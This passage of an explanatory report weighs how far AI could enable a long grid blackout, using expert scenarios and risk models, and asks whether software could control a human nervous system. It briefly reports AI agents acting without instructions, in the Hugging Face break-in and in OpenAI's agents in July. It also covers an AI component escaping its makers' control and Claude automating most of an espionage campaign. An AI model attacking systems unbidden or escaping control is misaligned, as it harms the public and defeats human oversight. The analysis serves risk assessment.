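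Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the worst reasonable scenario is an accident of roughly this kind. According to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian summary of a *Financial Times* article, he imagines an attack with an AI component that escapes its makers' control and spreads through vulnerable systems worldwide. His model is NotPetya, malware that hit Ukraine in 2017, then spread to other countries and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. He describes ambulances turned away, schools that can't pay their bills and shops that can't take payments. IT failures could cause all of these even if the electricity stayed on.

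### How automated the attacks are

In the same *Financial Times* article, from November 2026, Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, said that some of the cyber extortion incidents his team tracks involved AI. He also said that none of the incidents the team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI, which is some evidence against the takeover scenario.

The team's figures also suggest that AI is not the main reason for the long rise in extortion. The team tracked about 1,500 incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average increase of roughly 36% a year. It found about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the full-year total would be 10,000, or 41% more than in 2025. That would be only slightly faster than the average growth of the previous five years, and much of that earlier growth came before attackers had capable AI agents.

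An attack can be mostly automated without being "fully automated", and so still fit Orange's finding. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (November 2025) reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had automated 80 to 90% of a Chinese espionage campaign. Neither that campaign nor Monterrey would count as fully automated. The people involved may have done little of the work but made the most important decisions, such as whom to attack and when to stop.

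The finding also covers only extortion, in which someone usually has to choose a victim who can pay and then negotiate. A list of extortion cases would leave out the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of agents acted without anyone asking them to. The team could also have tracked an incident without examining it closely enough to recognise full automation. If it had examined 100 of the 7,500 incidents that closely and found no full automation, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or 225 incidents, because a sample of 100 would then have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.97 to the hundredth power).

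Orange's count stops at the end of September, just before an apparent surge. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 firms. Most reported a sharp rise in breaches in October, which many put at between 30% and 100%. Sygnia, an Israeli company, reported three times as many attacks as a year earlier and turned clients away. But Sophos and Huntress reported no increase in incidents compared with the previous October. Rapid7's total rose by 41%, while its number of severe incidents stayed level.

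Some firms in the survey counted incidents, and others counted requests for help. One break-in can produce three requests if an overwhelmed firm turns the victim away and the victim calls two more. But the increase is too widespread to be only a counting error. Rapid7's experience fits CISA's account of more intrusions by familiar methods. No firm is reported to have linked the surge to a power failure.

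### What investigators cannot see

The Monterrey case is unusual because investigators recovered so much of the AI-written material. They usually have to infer the use of AI from whatever an attacker leaves on the victim's computers, as CERT Polska did with the file-destroying script at the Polish manufacturer. They can miss AI use this way, because an attacker who uses AI only to understand a turbine manual leaves no trace of it on the victim's network. An investigator who expects AI may also wrongly attribute an ordinary, well-organised attack to it.

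Developers can see more than investigators can, but only when attackers use a model that runs on the developer's servers. After Anthropic's announcement in 2025, Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, pointed out that it covered only one model and that attackers were probably abusing others in similar ways. Nobody can see as much when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Victims often have reasons to stay silent, such as lawsuits or the fear of attracting other attackers, and sometimes they don't know what happened. In May 2025, intruders broke into an American utility and used stolen login details to move around its network. There were too few records from the neighbouring networks to tell whether the intruders had moved towards OT, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026), which summarises a yearly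 review by Dragos. A public list would probably record this case as an intrusion that never reached OT, even though that was never established.

Most of the public evidence also comes from companies that sell protection. Dragos concluded from Monterrey that passwords and firewalls are no longer enough and that utilities should monitor their OT networks, which Dragos sells software to do. The advice may well be right, though in this case a password stopped the intruder. Orange Cyberdefense made a deal in October 2026 to add a Mistral AI model to its products, according to CNA's *Orange unit signs deal to Mistral's latest AI cybersecurity model*. Both companies could gain from exaggerating what AI attackers can do. Dragos nevertheless said it had not seen autonomous AI attacks on industrial systems, and Orange said it had found no fully automated ones. Those statements deserve more weight than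 a warning from the same companies would.

States are the hardest attackers to judge from incidents. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who helped stop the WannaCry malware in 2017, told the *Financial Times* that most criminals will not pay to develop advanced attacks when a deceptive email gets them in for free. He said China, Russia and the United States build many of their capabilities for future use, so outsiders see only the ones they choose to use. The lack of any known AI-run attack on operational technology (OT) is therefore fairly good evidence about what criminals do at present, but much weaker evidence about what a major state could do to a power grid in a war.

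## How analysts estimate the risk of an AI-enabled blackout

Analysts estimate the risk from a scenario rather than by counting past cases, because no publicly confirmed cyberattack has blacked out a whole country. They choose an amount of harm, work out how large an outage would cause it, list what an attacker would have to do, and ask who could do it and would want to. Then they estimate how much AI would help with each step. A mistake in an early step affects every later one. Two published analyses differ by a factor of eight on how many generators an attacker would have to destroy.

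### What $100 billion of damage would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by Matthew van der Merwe for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in July 2026, starts with an attack that costs the economy $100 billion. He estimates that causing that much damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. The cost works out to about $143 per person per day.

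He adds that such a blackout would be four orders of magnitude (about 10,000 times) more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. A hundred million people without power for 168 hours lose 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 230,000 customers for one to six hours, or 0.23 to 1.38 million customer-hours. Counting each customer as one person, the ratio is between about 12,000 and 73,000. A customer is usually a household or a business, and if 2.5 people shared each connection, the ratio would be between about 4,900 and 29,000. Both ranges are roughly consistent with his estimate.

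On the same assumption, the blackout in GovAI's scenario affects about 170 times as many people as the Ukrainian one and lasts 28 to 168 times as long. Accidental blackouts have come much closer to that size than to that duration. Those of 2003 and 2025 each cut off about 50 million people, half the number in the scenario, but Spain recovered within a day in 2025, and the last American customers had power again within four days in 2003. An attacker would have to cut off twice as many people and keep the power off for considerably longer, while thousands of engineers tried to restore it.

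### Fifty generators or four hundred

Several later analyses build on a scenario that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published with the University of Cambridge in 2015. In it, hackers black out fifteen American states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without power. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* puts the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The difference depends mainly on how long it takes to restore power, according to JD Supra's *Lloyd’s Report Highlights Risk of Cyberattacks on National Power Grid*.

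*Electric grid cyberattack* (Tomes, 2024), which came out of a two-week research project, examines the middle version of a Lloyd's scenario. In it, malware damages fifty generators with a combined output of 18,000 MW, and the grid collapses. Operators need up to three days to restore half the power and 21 days to restore 90%. Lloyd's estimates direct losses of $130 billion, or $544 billion in total when wider effects over five years are included.

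If power returned at a steady rate between those points, the average person would lose the equivalent of nearly eight full days of electricity in the first three weeks. For 93 million people, that is about 710 million person-days, almost exactly the size of GovAI's blackout. The direct cost would be about $180 per person per day. The two estimates of what a long blackout costs are fairly close, but this only mildly supports either one, because few detailed public estimates exist and later analysts tend to rely on the same ones.

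Tomes disagrees with Lloyd's about whether fifty damaged generators could cause such an outage. Lloyd's treats the lost 18,000 MW as 10% of generating capacity. Tomes argues that if the rest of the grid shut down undamaged, operators could restore over 90% of service within about a day. Gas turbines and renewables, which make up roughly 60% of American capacity, restart quickly, and steam plants need 18 to 24 hours. Tomes estimates that attackers would have to destroy 50 to 60% of the generation on the eastern American grid, or about 400 generators, to keep half the power off for longer.

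This is a good objection, but the slow recovery in 2003 suggests that Tomes is too optimistic about the restart. There might also be too few lines to carry power from the surviving generators to the regions that had lost it. The number an attacker would need is probably between 50 and 400, depending on the season, the location and the reserves available that day.

Disabling even fifty generators might require attacking many more. In a 2017 memo, the Council on Foreign Relations describes the 10% in Lloyd's scenario as the share of *targeted* generators that had to go down. On that reading, the hackers would have attacked about 500 generators to disable fifty.

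Lloyd's also assumed that utilities would hesitate to reconnect equipment until they knew what had damaged it. Tomes considers such caution the more plausible route to a long outage, because the attacker would need to damage less. In 2021, criminals encrypted the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the OT that ran the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, because it did not know how far the intruders had got, and kept it offline for six days. A grid operator would face far more pressure to restart, so six days is probably not a good guide to how long a blackout would last. But a short attack that operators did not understand could cause a longer outage than the damage alone would suggest.

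### Why coordination is the hard part

GovAI considers two ways of causing the $100 billion blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascading failure and then keep the grid from recovering. Solving a single narrow technical problem would not put either attack within reach. The main constraint seems to be organisational, because attackers would have to combine many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets.

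Small changes in the chance of detection at each site can greatly change the chance that a large campaign stays secret. Suppose attackers need hidden access to 100 sites, and at each site there is a 1% chance that defenders notice and warn everyone else. If the sites are independent, the chance that the campaign stays secret is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. With a 3% chance of detection at each site, it falls to about 5%, and with 0.3%, it rises to about 74%. The attackers must also keep their access for months while utilities change passwords and update software, so Tomes expects they would have to break into more sites than they finally need.

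Studying a hundred networks takes a great deal of skilled labour, and AI agents can supply some of it cheaply. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, suggests that large numbers of agents can also work on one target together. But agents that work fast and carelessly would raise the risk of discovery at every site. The chance of detection matters most in this calculation, yet it is one of the least measured quantities. Tomes pointed out in 2024 that hardly anyone had tested how well AI could avoid detection, and two years later the AI Security Institute's mock networks still carried no penalty for setting off alarms.

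The lack of a single bottleneck also makes it harder for AI developers to design a test that warns them when a model becomes dangerous, because models may slowly get better at all the necessary skills without crossing an obvious threshold.

### The case for a $10 billion threshold

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion blackout is a poor threshold for triggering costly measures aimed only at that scenario. A model that could enable fairly unskilled people to carry out such an attack would probably also pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry it out without AI, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside an active conflict. It is therefore unclear whether making the attack easier for them would make it more likely.

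The argument about unskilled attackers depends on developers noticing the other dangers first. A developer that tests carefully for biological weapons and finds nothing would learn little about the risk to the grid, and safeguards against one kind of misuse may not stop another. Still, it is reasonable not to design an expensive safeguard for one of the hardest attacks on the list.

GovAI thinks attacks that cause $10 billion of damage are "qualitatively easier" and may provide more useful thresholds. At the same cost per person-day, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days, such as 50 million people without power for about 34 hours. The accidental blackout of 2003 was close to this size. An attacker would not have to destroy large machines or fight the operators for a week. Such an attack would still be difficult, because it would have to be more than a thousand times as disruptive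 as the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

Ordinary cybercrime could pass the higher threshold without any power cut. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year: $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year. But the 90% confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a rise of that size would be hard to detect.

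In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead, a research fellow at GovAI, says the historical damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big". He cites NotPetya, perhaps the costliest attack ever, at $10 billion. Past damage is a sensible starting point for estimating the risk of ordinary attacks, but it is less informative about an attack unlike any before it, especially if AI changes who can attempt one.

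### A model built from expert estimates

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on every step. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, two of them against electric utilities, and used the same formula for each:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

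If AI modestly increases the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they cause, the overall risk can rise a lot. For example, using invented numbers, if ten groups each made two attempts a year, with a 1% chance of success and $5 billion of damage per success, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the expected harm would be about five times as large, because 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5.1.

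Murray and colleagues used a public catalogue of attackers' methods to divide each attack into up to fourteen stages, and assumed that the attacker had to succeed at every stage they included. The chance of success is therefore itself a product of the chances at each stage. They first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve problems of a certain difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. One benchmark consists of competition puzzles and the other of real software flaws. Neither tests knowledge of industrial equipment, so they are a weak guide to sabotage at a utility.

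Both utility scenarios involve a leading state or a similarly capable institution. In the smaller one, the target is a regional company with about 500,000 customers, and tens of thousands of them lose power for hours or days. In the larger one, the company has seven to nine million customers, and about one million lose power. Here are the scenarios next to a real blackout:

| Blackout | Without power | Duration | Cost |
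|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, middle version | 93 million people | Half restored in 3 days, 90% in 21 | $130 billion in direct losses |
| GovAI | About 100 million people | About a week | $100 billion |
| Murray and colleagues, large utility | About 1 million customers | Not specified | Billions of dollars |
| Murray and colleagues, small utility | Tens of thousands of customers | Hours to days | Not specified |
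| North America, 2003 (an accident) | About 50 million people | Up to 4 days for US customers | $4 billion to $10 billion |

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. A computer combined the answers by repeatedly picking one expert at random and drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This avoids mixing one person's pessimism about the number of attackers with another's optimism about the damage.

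The nine experts did this for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to give fifty estimates, and repeating this nine times would have taken too long. For the utilities, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by playing five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

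In the ransomware scenario, which both humans and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower, and the humans predicted much larger increases in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same bias applies to the utility scenarios, they understate the effect of AI. The human estimates may also be wrong. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the figure without AI, and another expert gave the same answer whatever the AI could do.

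In the risk model, the AI of October 2025 already increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, including those for both utilities. For the large utility, the simulated experts thought that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that one able to solve every benchmark problem probably could. Such an AI would increase the number of attackers proportionally more for large utilities than for small ones, though successful attacks would increase more against the small ones. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

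Some of the reasoning already looks doubtful. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts all treated properly separated networks as a barrier that no AI could overcome. A utility relies on the same kind of barrier between its office computers and its breakers. A year later, AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory often found a way around such barriers, so estimates based on the experts' assumption would now be too low. However, the risk model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve in response, and both assumptions push the estimates up.

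The formula also works poorly for attacks that have never happened. If nobody has attempted a week-long national blackout, the number of yearly attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying it by ten still gives zero. Analysts then have to estimate an absolute number with no past cases to base it on. Expected harm can also hide a rare disaster, because a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million every year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest modelling the extreme outcomes separately.

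Yuan and Murphy (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend a similar network of linked probabilities and use phishing as their case study. The method suits phishing much better than blackouts because phishing happens constantly, so researchers can compare their estimates with actual attacks.

### Who would want a long blackout

The capable attackers in these scenarios are mostly states, which have reasons to limit the damage they cause. In Murray and colleagues' utility scenarios, the attacker wants to cause economic damage and weaken public confidence without provoking full retaliation. This restraint is one reason the larger scenario affects a million customers instead of a hundred million people.

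BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* makes the opposing argument that cyberattacks appeal to states because states can deny them, but denial has limited value. Russia has not escaped blame for the attacks on Ukraine and Poland. If 100 million people lost power for a week, an American president would probably not wait for proof that would satisfy a court. Deniability is more useful in small attacks, where the victim may prefer not to respond, or when a state can make another country look responsible.

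Retaliation is a much weaker deterrent once a war has begun. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* says that China has shown interest in being able to disrupt important American infrastructure in a future conflict. The United States has made similar preparations. Tomes describes a reported American plan, called Nitro Zeus, to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear negotiations failed. He doubts how real it was, because leaking such a plan would have strengthened the American position in the talks.

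In January 2026, US Cyber Command reportedly turned power off and on in Venezuela to support the mission that captured Nicolás Maduro, according to CSIS. If the report is accurate, a state with excellent hackers used them to cause an outage it could reverse. Such an outage is very different from the long blackout in GovAI's scenario, and probably more useful to an army that wants power restored afterwards.

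The Council on Foreign Relations worried in 2017 that criminal gangs might buy the ability to hold a grid to ransom. But a gang needs a victim who can pay and a government that doesn't treat the crime as an act of war, so blacking out a third of the country would be a poor way to make money. Criminals would more plausibly cause a blackout by accident, much as the attack on Colonial Pipeline led the company to shut down equipment that the criminals had not attacked. Terrorists would have fewer reasons for restraint than either states or criminals, but they have also had much less of the organisation that GovAI considers essential. If AI supplied that organisation, the argument that fear of retaliation deters attackers would no longer be very reassuring.

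GovAI's report and the model by Murray and colleagues both estimate the risk from people who misuse AI. Neither estimate covers an agent that attacks without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Deterrence may not work on such an agent, and there are too few cases to estimate how often one would target a utility.

### How far apart the experts are

Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Axios that an attack on a scale not seen before was "assured", perhaps in one year or in five, though he was not speaking specifically about the grid. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Mandiant founder Kevin Mandia listed utilities first among the possible targets of a very large attack, but he expects the attack to hit a few specific targets rather than every sector at once.

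Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, said in March 2026 that the threat to the grid was "escalating and intensifying" and that the grid's growth gave attackers more targets. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) notes that the country has so far avoided a large-scale breach. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025), by contrast, calls a large attack on the grid "extremely difficult" and uses the example of hurricanes to question whether a long blackout would lead to widespread violence.

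Tomes is the only one of these analysts to give a yearly probability. He put the chance of a successful $100 billion attack on the American grid at 0.1 to 1% a year, which he called an informed subjective guess. If the risk stays constant, that is about 1 to 10% over ten years. He made the guess in 2024, when the best models were far less capable than they are now, and warned that rapid progress might force him to raise it. If AI made the attack ten times as likely, his range would become 1 to 10% a year.

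These people disagree less than they seem to, because they are predicting different events. An attack that cut off two million American customers for a day would fit Hayden's warning and be by far the largest cyberattack on any grid, but it would be only about 1/140 the size of GovAI's blackout, assuming 2.5 people per connection. Hayden could be right about the next five years while Tomes is right that the $100 billion version is very unlikely. Hayden's prediction is hard to prove wrong because he gives no firm deadline.

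The record of attacks is too short to test estimates of such a small yearly risk, so the estimates are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Grid engineers could use a good simulation to study whether an attacker needs 50 generators or 400, and laboratories could test this year how often AI agents reveal themselves.

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate. If Tomes's range is right and a successful attack causes $130 billion in direct losses, the expected loss is $130 million to $1.3 billion a year. If the $237 million that the Energy Department has offered for grid equipment reduced this loss by a fifth for ten years, it would save $260 million to $2.6 billion. Even the low end is slightly more than the amount spent, and the equipment would also help after storms. Deciding whether to release a particular AI model is much harder, because it depends on how much the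 model changes the probability of a successful attack, and nobody yet has a good way to measure that.

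## Whether software could control a human nervous system

To take over a human nervous system, as in *The Matrix*, software would have to move a person's muscles and change what they see. This depends on the same four claims as a takeover of the grid. The idea has some basis, because nerves work by electricity and doctors already use electricity to make them fire. But a nerve fires only in a fairly strong electric field, and few machines can produce one inside a body.

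### How a nerve fires

A nerve cell pumps charged atoms, or ions, across its membrane until the inside is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. If something reduces this difference by roughly 15 millivolts at one spot, channels in the membrane open and sodium ions rush in, reversing the voltage there for about a thousandth of a second. This triggers the same change in the next stretch of membrane, so a pulse travels along the cell's fibre to a muscle or another nerve cell.

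A nerve pulse is all or nothing, so a cell sends a stronger signal by firing more often. The effect depends on where the fibre leads. A pulse in the optic nerve registers as light, while one in a motor nerve makes a muscle contract. Making nerves fire is therefore much easier than making them carry a chosen message, which requires correctly timed pulses in many separate fibres.

An outside electric field can start a pulse by pushing ions along the fibre. In a steady field, the voltage across the membrane at the end of a long fibre changes by about

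ΔV = E × λ

where E is the field in volts per metre and λ is the distance over which a voltage change fades to about a third as it spreads along the fibre. If λ is 3 millimetres, a plausible value for a thick fibre, a change of 15 millivolts takes a field of 5 volts per metre.

This rough estimate agrees with the 2010 exposure guidelines of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), whose limits many governments use. The guidelines put the lowest thresholds for stimulating nerves outside the brain and spinal cord at about 4 to 6 volts per metre in the tissue. The retina is more sensitive. EMF-Portal's *Low frequency (0.1 Hz–1 kHz)*, a German reference page, reports that 50 to 100 millivolts per metre can produce phosphenes, which are harmless flickers at the edge of vision.

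### The field from a cable

A changing magnetic field induces an electric field in the body. Treat a person's trunk as a disc of radius r in a magnetic field of strength B that alternates f times a second. By Faraday's law, the voltage around the edge of the disc equals the rate at which the magnetic flux through it changes, which at its peak is 2πf × πr²B. Dividing by the circumference, 2πr, gives

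E = π × f × r × B

At 50 Hz, with r = 0.1 metres and B = 100 microtesla, E is about 1.6 millivolts per metre. A nerve threshold of 4 volts per metre is about 2,500 times as high, and the weakest field that produces phosphenes is about 30 times as high. 100 microtesla is the public reference level at 50 Hz in ICNIRP's 1998 guidelines, which British policy still follows. *Electromagnetic fields*, guidance that the UK Health Security Agency updated in May 2026, says typical public exposures are well below the guidelines.

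The formula is crude, because a body is not a disc and its tissues conduct electricity differently, but it still gives a sensible answer for much stronger fields. According to EMF-Portal, serious stimulation of nerves and muscles at 50 Hz occurs above 500 millitesla, for which the formula gives 7.9 volts per metre. The first serious effect at that strength could be ventricular fibrillation, a disordered heartbeat that can kill within minutes. Involuntary movements of the arms and legs require a field at least five times stronger, so anyone who tried to move a person this way would risk killing them first.

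Control of the power grid would not help. The magnetic field around a long wire is

B = 2 × 10⁻⁷ × I / d

where I is the current in amperes and d is the distance in metres. To reach 250 millitesla, enough to induce about 4 volts per metre at 50 Hz, ten metres from a power line, the line would have to carry 12.5 million amperes. A large transmission line carries a few thousand, and its relays would disconnect it long before the current reached a million. The line's electric field does even less, because the body keeps most of it out. According to EMF-Portal, the field inside the body is several hundred thousand to a million times weaker than the one outside.

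Raising the frequency reduces the magnetic field needed to stimulate a nerve, but only up to a point. At 3,000 Hz, the formula gives 4 volts per metre for a magnetic field of about 4 millitesla, still 40 times the 100 microtesla above. At higher frequencies, the field reverses before the membrane can charge, so the threshold rises about as fast as the induced field. Phones and wireless routers use frequencies around a billion hertz and above, where the established effect on tissue is slight heating.

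An MRI scanner can stimulate nerves in people who have no implant. It rapidly switches magnetic fields around the patient, who may feel tingling or a twitch. Software controls the switching, so manufacturers build in limits. But the patient has to lie inside the scanner, and an occasional twitch is far from a directed movement.

### How a magnetic coil makes brain cells fire

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a magnetic field applied from outside the skull to make brain cells fire. A clinician holds a coil against the scalp, and a stimulator sends a pulse of several thousand amperes through it. The coil used in *Causal role of the angular gyrus in insight-driven memory reconfiguration*, a memory experiment, produces a magnetic field of up to 2 tesla.

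The speed of the pulse matters as much as its strength. If the field reaches 2 tesla in a ten-thousandth of a second, it changes at 20,000 tesla per second. The same law then gives

E = (r / 2) × (rate of change of B)

For a loop with a radius of 3.5 centimetres, that is 350 volts per metre at the coil. The field is weaker in the brain, a couple of centimetres further in. *Investigating the cortical regions involved in MEP modulation in tDCS* uses 100 volts per metre as the established threshold for a muscle response to TMS. This threshold is much higher than the one for nerves in the body, partly because the pulse is so short and fibres in the brain are thinner. In the paper's computer model, a pulse just strong enough to cause a muscle response exceeded the threshold only at the crests of the brain folds that handle movement and touch.

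The coil works only at close range. One metre in front of a simple circular coil of this size, the magnetic field is about 23,000 times weaker than at its centre. The electric field induced in a head there would be about 0.04 volts per metre, less than 1/2,000 of what is needed to stimulate the brain. A program that took over a TMS machine could therefore affect only the person under the coil, who could move away.

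Even under the coil, the effects are imprecise. A single pulse can make a thumb twitch, and repeated pulses can briefly interrupt speech. Doctors treat depression with courses of repeated pulses, usually over several weeks. Each pulse affects a large number of cells at once, regardless of what each cell was doing, so it doesn't send a thought.

Electric fields too weak to make resting cells fire can still influence active ones. *Weak rTMS-induced electric fields produce neural entrainment in humans* reports that brain rhythms followed magnetic pulses whose average field in the target area was above 1 volt per metre, the level at which earlier animal experiments had found immediate effects. Another technique passes a small current between electrodes on the scalp and produces fields of only tenths of a volt per metre. Researchers have not agreed on the minimum field it needs to have an effect.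 But a field of 1.6 millivolts per metre is about 600 times weaker than the one in the rhythm experiment, and slightly shifting a brain rhythm does not amount to controlling a person's actions.

Research on exposure limits is also unfinished. ICNIRP's *Gaps in Knowledge Relevant to the "Guidelines for Limiting Exposure"* (2020) treats phosphenes and nerve stimulation as well supported, and reports that research has not consistently shown other effects. The commission is now revising its low-frequency guidelines, and ICNIRP (2026) describes a workshop in Australia in June on the evidence. Germany's federal radiation protection office (BfS) concluded from phosphene experiments published in 2024 that the present limits are sufficiently cautious. New evidence might well change a limit by a factor of two or five, but it would have to reveal an error of more than a thousandfold for an ordinary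 cable to make nerves fire.

### Harm through a screen

Software could affect the nervous system more easily through the senses. A program that controls a screen does not have to induce an electric field in the body, because the eyes already convert light into nerve signals. In a few people, flashing light or certain patterns make large groups of brain cells fire together, which can cause a seizure.

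Photosensitive epilepsy affects roughly one person in 4,000. Other common estimates give a similar figure of one in 3,300, since about 1% of people have epilepsy and about 3% of those are photosensitive. The condition is much more common in children and teenagers. Some people learn they have it only when they have their first seizure in front of a screen.

On 16 December 1997, an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* showed several seconds of rapidly alternating red and blue light. About 685 children went to hospital, some with seizures and others with headaches, nausea or blurred vision. Nobody died. News programmes replayed the scene, and reports later put the number of children with symptoms at about 12,000. Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued in 2001 that many of these later cases were mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through fear and suggestion.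 This seems plausible for the milder complaints, but it doesn't explain the seizures.

The makers of the cartoon did not mean to hurt anyone, but other people have used flashing images to cause seizures deliberately. In December 2016, someone sent one on Twitter to Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist who had written publicly about his epilepsy. The message told him he deserved a seizure, and he had a seizure. The FBI arrested a Maryland man the following March, and a Texas grand jury charged him with assault, listing the image among the deadly weapons. There had been earlier attacks. *Brainjacking* (2016), a review of the security of brain implants by Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, mentions one in 2008 that put flashing images on a website for people with epilepsy, apparently for amusement.

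A program could do the same on a larger scale. If it showed such images to ten million people, about 2,500 of them would have photosensitive epilepsy. Some of those would have a seizure, and some could be badly hurt, for instance by falling. Nearly everyone else would only be annoyed. The attacker could not choose what the people having seizures did next, because a seizure disrupts coordinated movement.

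The safeguards are simple and fairly old. Japanese broadcasters adopted limits on flashing after the *Pokémon* episode, and British ones already had them. Guidelines for websites allow no more than three flashes in any second unless the flashing is small or faint. Software can check a video before anyone sees it, and users can turn off autoplay for videos and animations. In Britain, the Online Safety Act of 2023 made it a crime to send flashing images in order to cause a seizure.

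### Implants that read and implants that stimulate

A neurostimulator is a device, usually implanted, that sends electrical pulses to nerves or the brain. A surgeon can put its electrodes right next to nerve cells, where a tiny current is enough to make them fire. Recording implants only measure the voltages that cells produce, and software translates the measurements into commands, for example to move a cursor.

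Someone who hijacked a recording implant could steal the data or misdirect the cursor, but could not make cells fire unless the hardware could also stimulate them, so the safest recording implant has no stimulating circuit. An implant's purpose does not always show whether it can stimulate. In 2019 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, described a chip designed to stimulate on every channel, though it had not yet demonstrated this.

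Doctors have mostly used stimulation to relieve symptoms or replace a missing sense. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve and let many deaf people follow speech. In deep brain stimulation, electrodes inside the brain reduce the tremor and stiffness of conditions such as Parkinson's disease. More than 100,000 people had received it by 2016, according to Pycroft and colleagues. Some tremors fade within seconds of the device being turned on and return soon after it is turned off, so a software setting can change how a person moves.

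Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh have also produced artificial touch. They put electrodes in the touch area of Nathan Copeland's brain. Copeland is paralysed in all four limbs, and pulses from the electrodes felt to him like pressure on his fingers. In 2021 the team reported that this feedback halved the time he typically needed to grasp and move objects with a robotic arm, from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds.

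Electrical pulses in the brain's visual area make people see spots of light. In 2020, researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas described people, some of them blind, who recognised letters when electrodes traced the shapes one spot after another. This is still very far from producing an image that anyone could mistake for the real world.

The closest software has come to controlling a human body was in an Ohio experiment with Ian Burkhart, who was paralysed from the chest down by a diving accident. A computer read signals from an implant in his brain and stimulated the matching muscles through a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm. By 2016 he could grasp a bottle and pour from it. The computer was responding to his attempts to move his hand, but a faulty or hostile program could presumably have moved his fingers against his wishes while he wore the sleeve.

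### The steered rats and the stopped bull

In 2002, Sanjiv Talwar, John Chapin and colleagues at the State University of New York steered five rats by remote control. They put electrodes in the brain areas that receive signals from the left and right whiskers, so that a pulse felt to the rat like a touch on one side. When the rat turned toward that side, the researchers stimulated a brain region involved in reward. After training, a person with a laptop could guide the rats from up to 500 metres away, up ladders and across brightly lit open ground, which rats usually avoid.

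This rat experiment is probably the best demonstration that someone can direct a whole animal through its brain. But the electrodes only gave the rat cues and rewards, and its own brain still controlled its legs as it walked, balanced and climbed. The researchers had to operate on each rat and train it, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a program could do to an untrained brain.

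José Delgado, a Spanish scientist at Yale, had given a more famous demonstration decades earlier. He stepped into a bullring with a radio transmitter and stopped a charging bull by stimulating its brain. Most accounts date this to 1963, but Marzullo (2017), in *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado´s Radio Controlled Bulls*, puts the experiments in 1964. Osmundsen (1965), in *'Matador' With a Radio Stops Wired Bull*, on the front page of the *New York Times*, made the control sound complete, writing that the bull was "obeying commands in his brain" and that a second button made it turn and trot away.

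Delgado never published the work formally. Marzullo, a neuroscientist, translated a chapter Delgado wrote in 1981 for a Spanish encyclopedia of bullfighting. The chapter concentrates on two bulls. Cayetano turned in circles during stimulation, to the left or right depending on which side of the brain Delgado stimulated. Lucero stopped in mid-charge, stood still until the stimulation ended, then charged again furiously. On one occasion the transmitter failed and the bull reached Delgado, who escaped frightened but unhurt.

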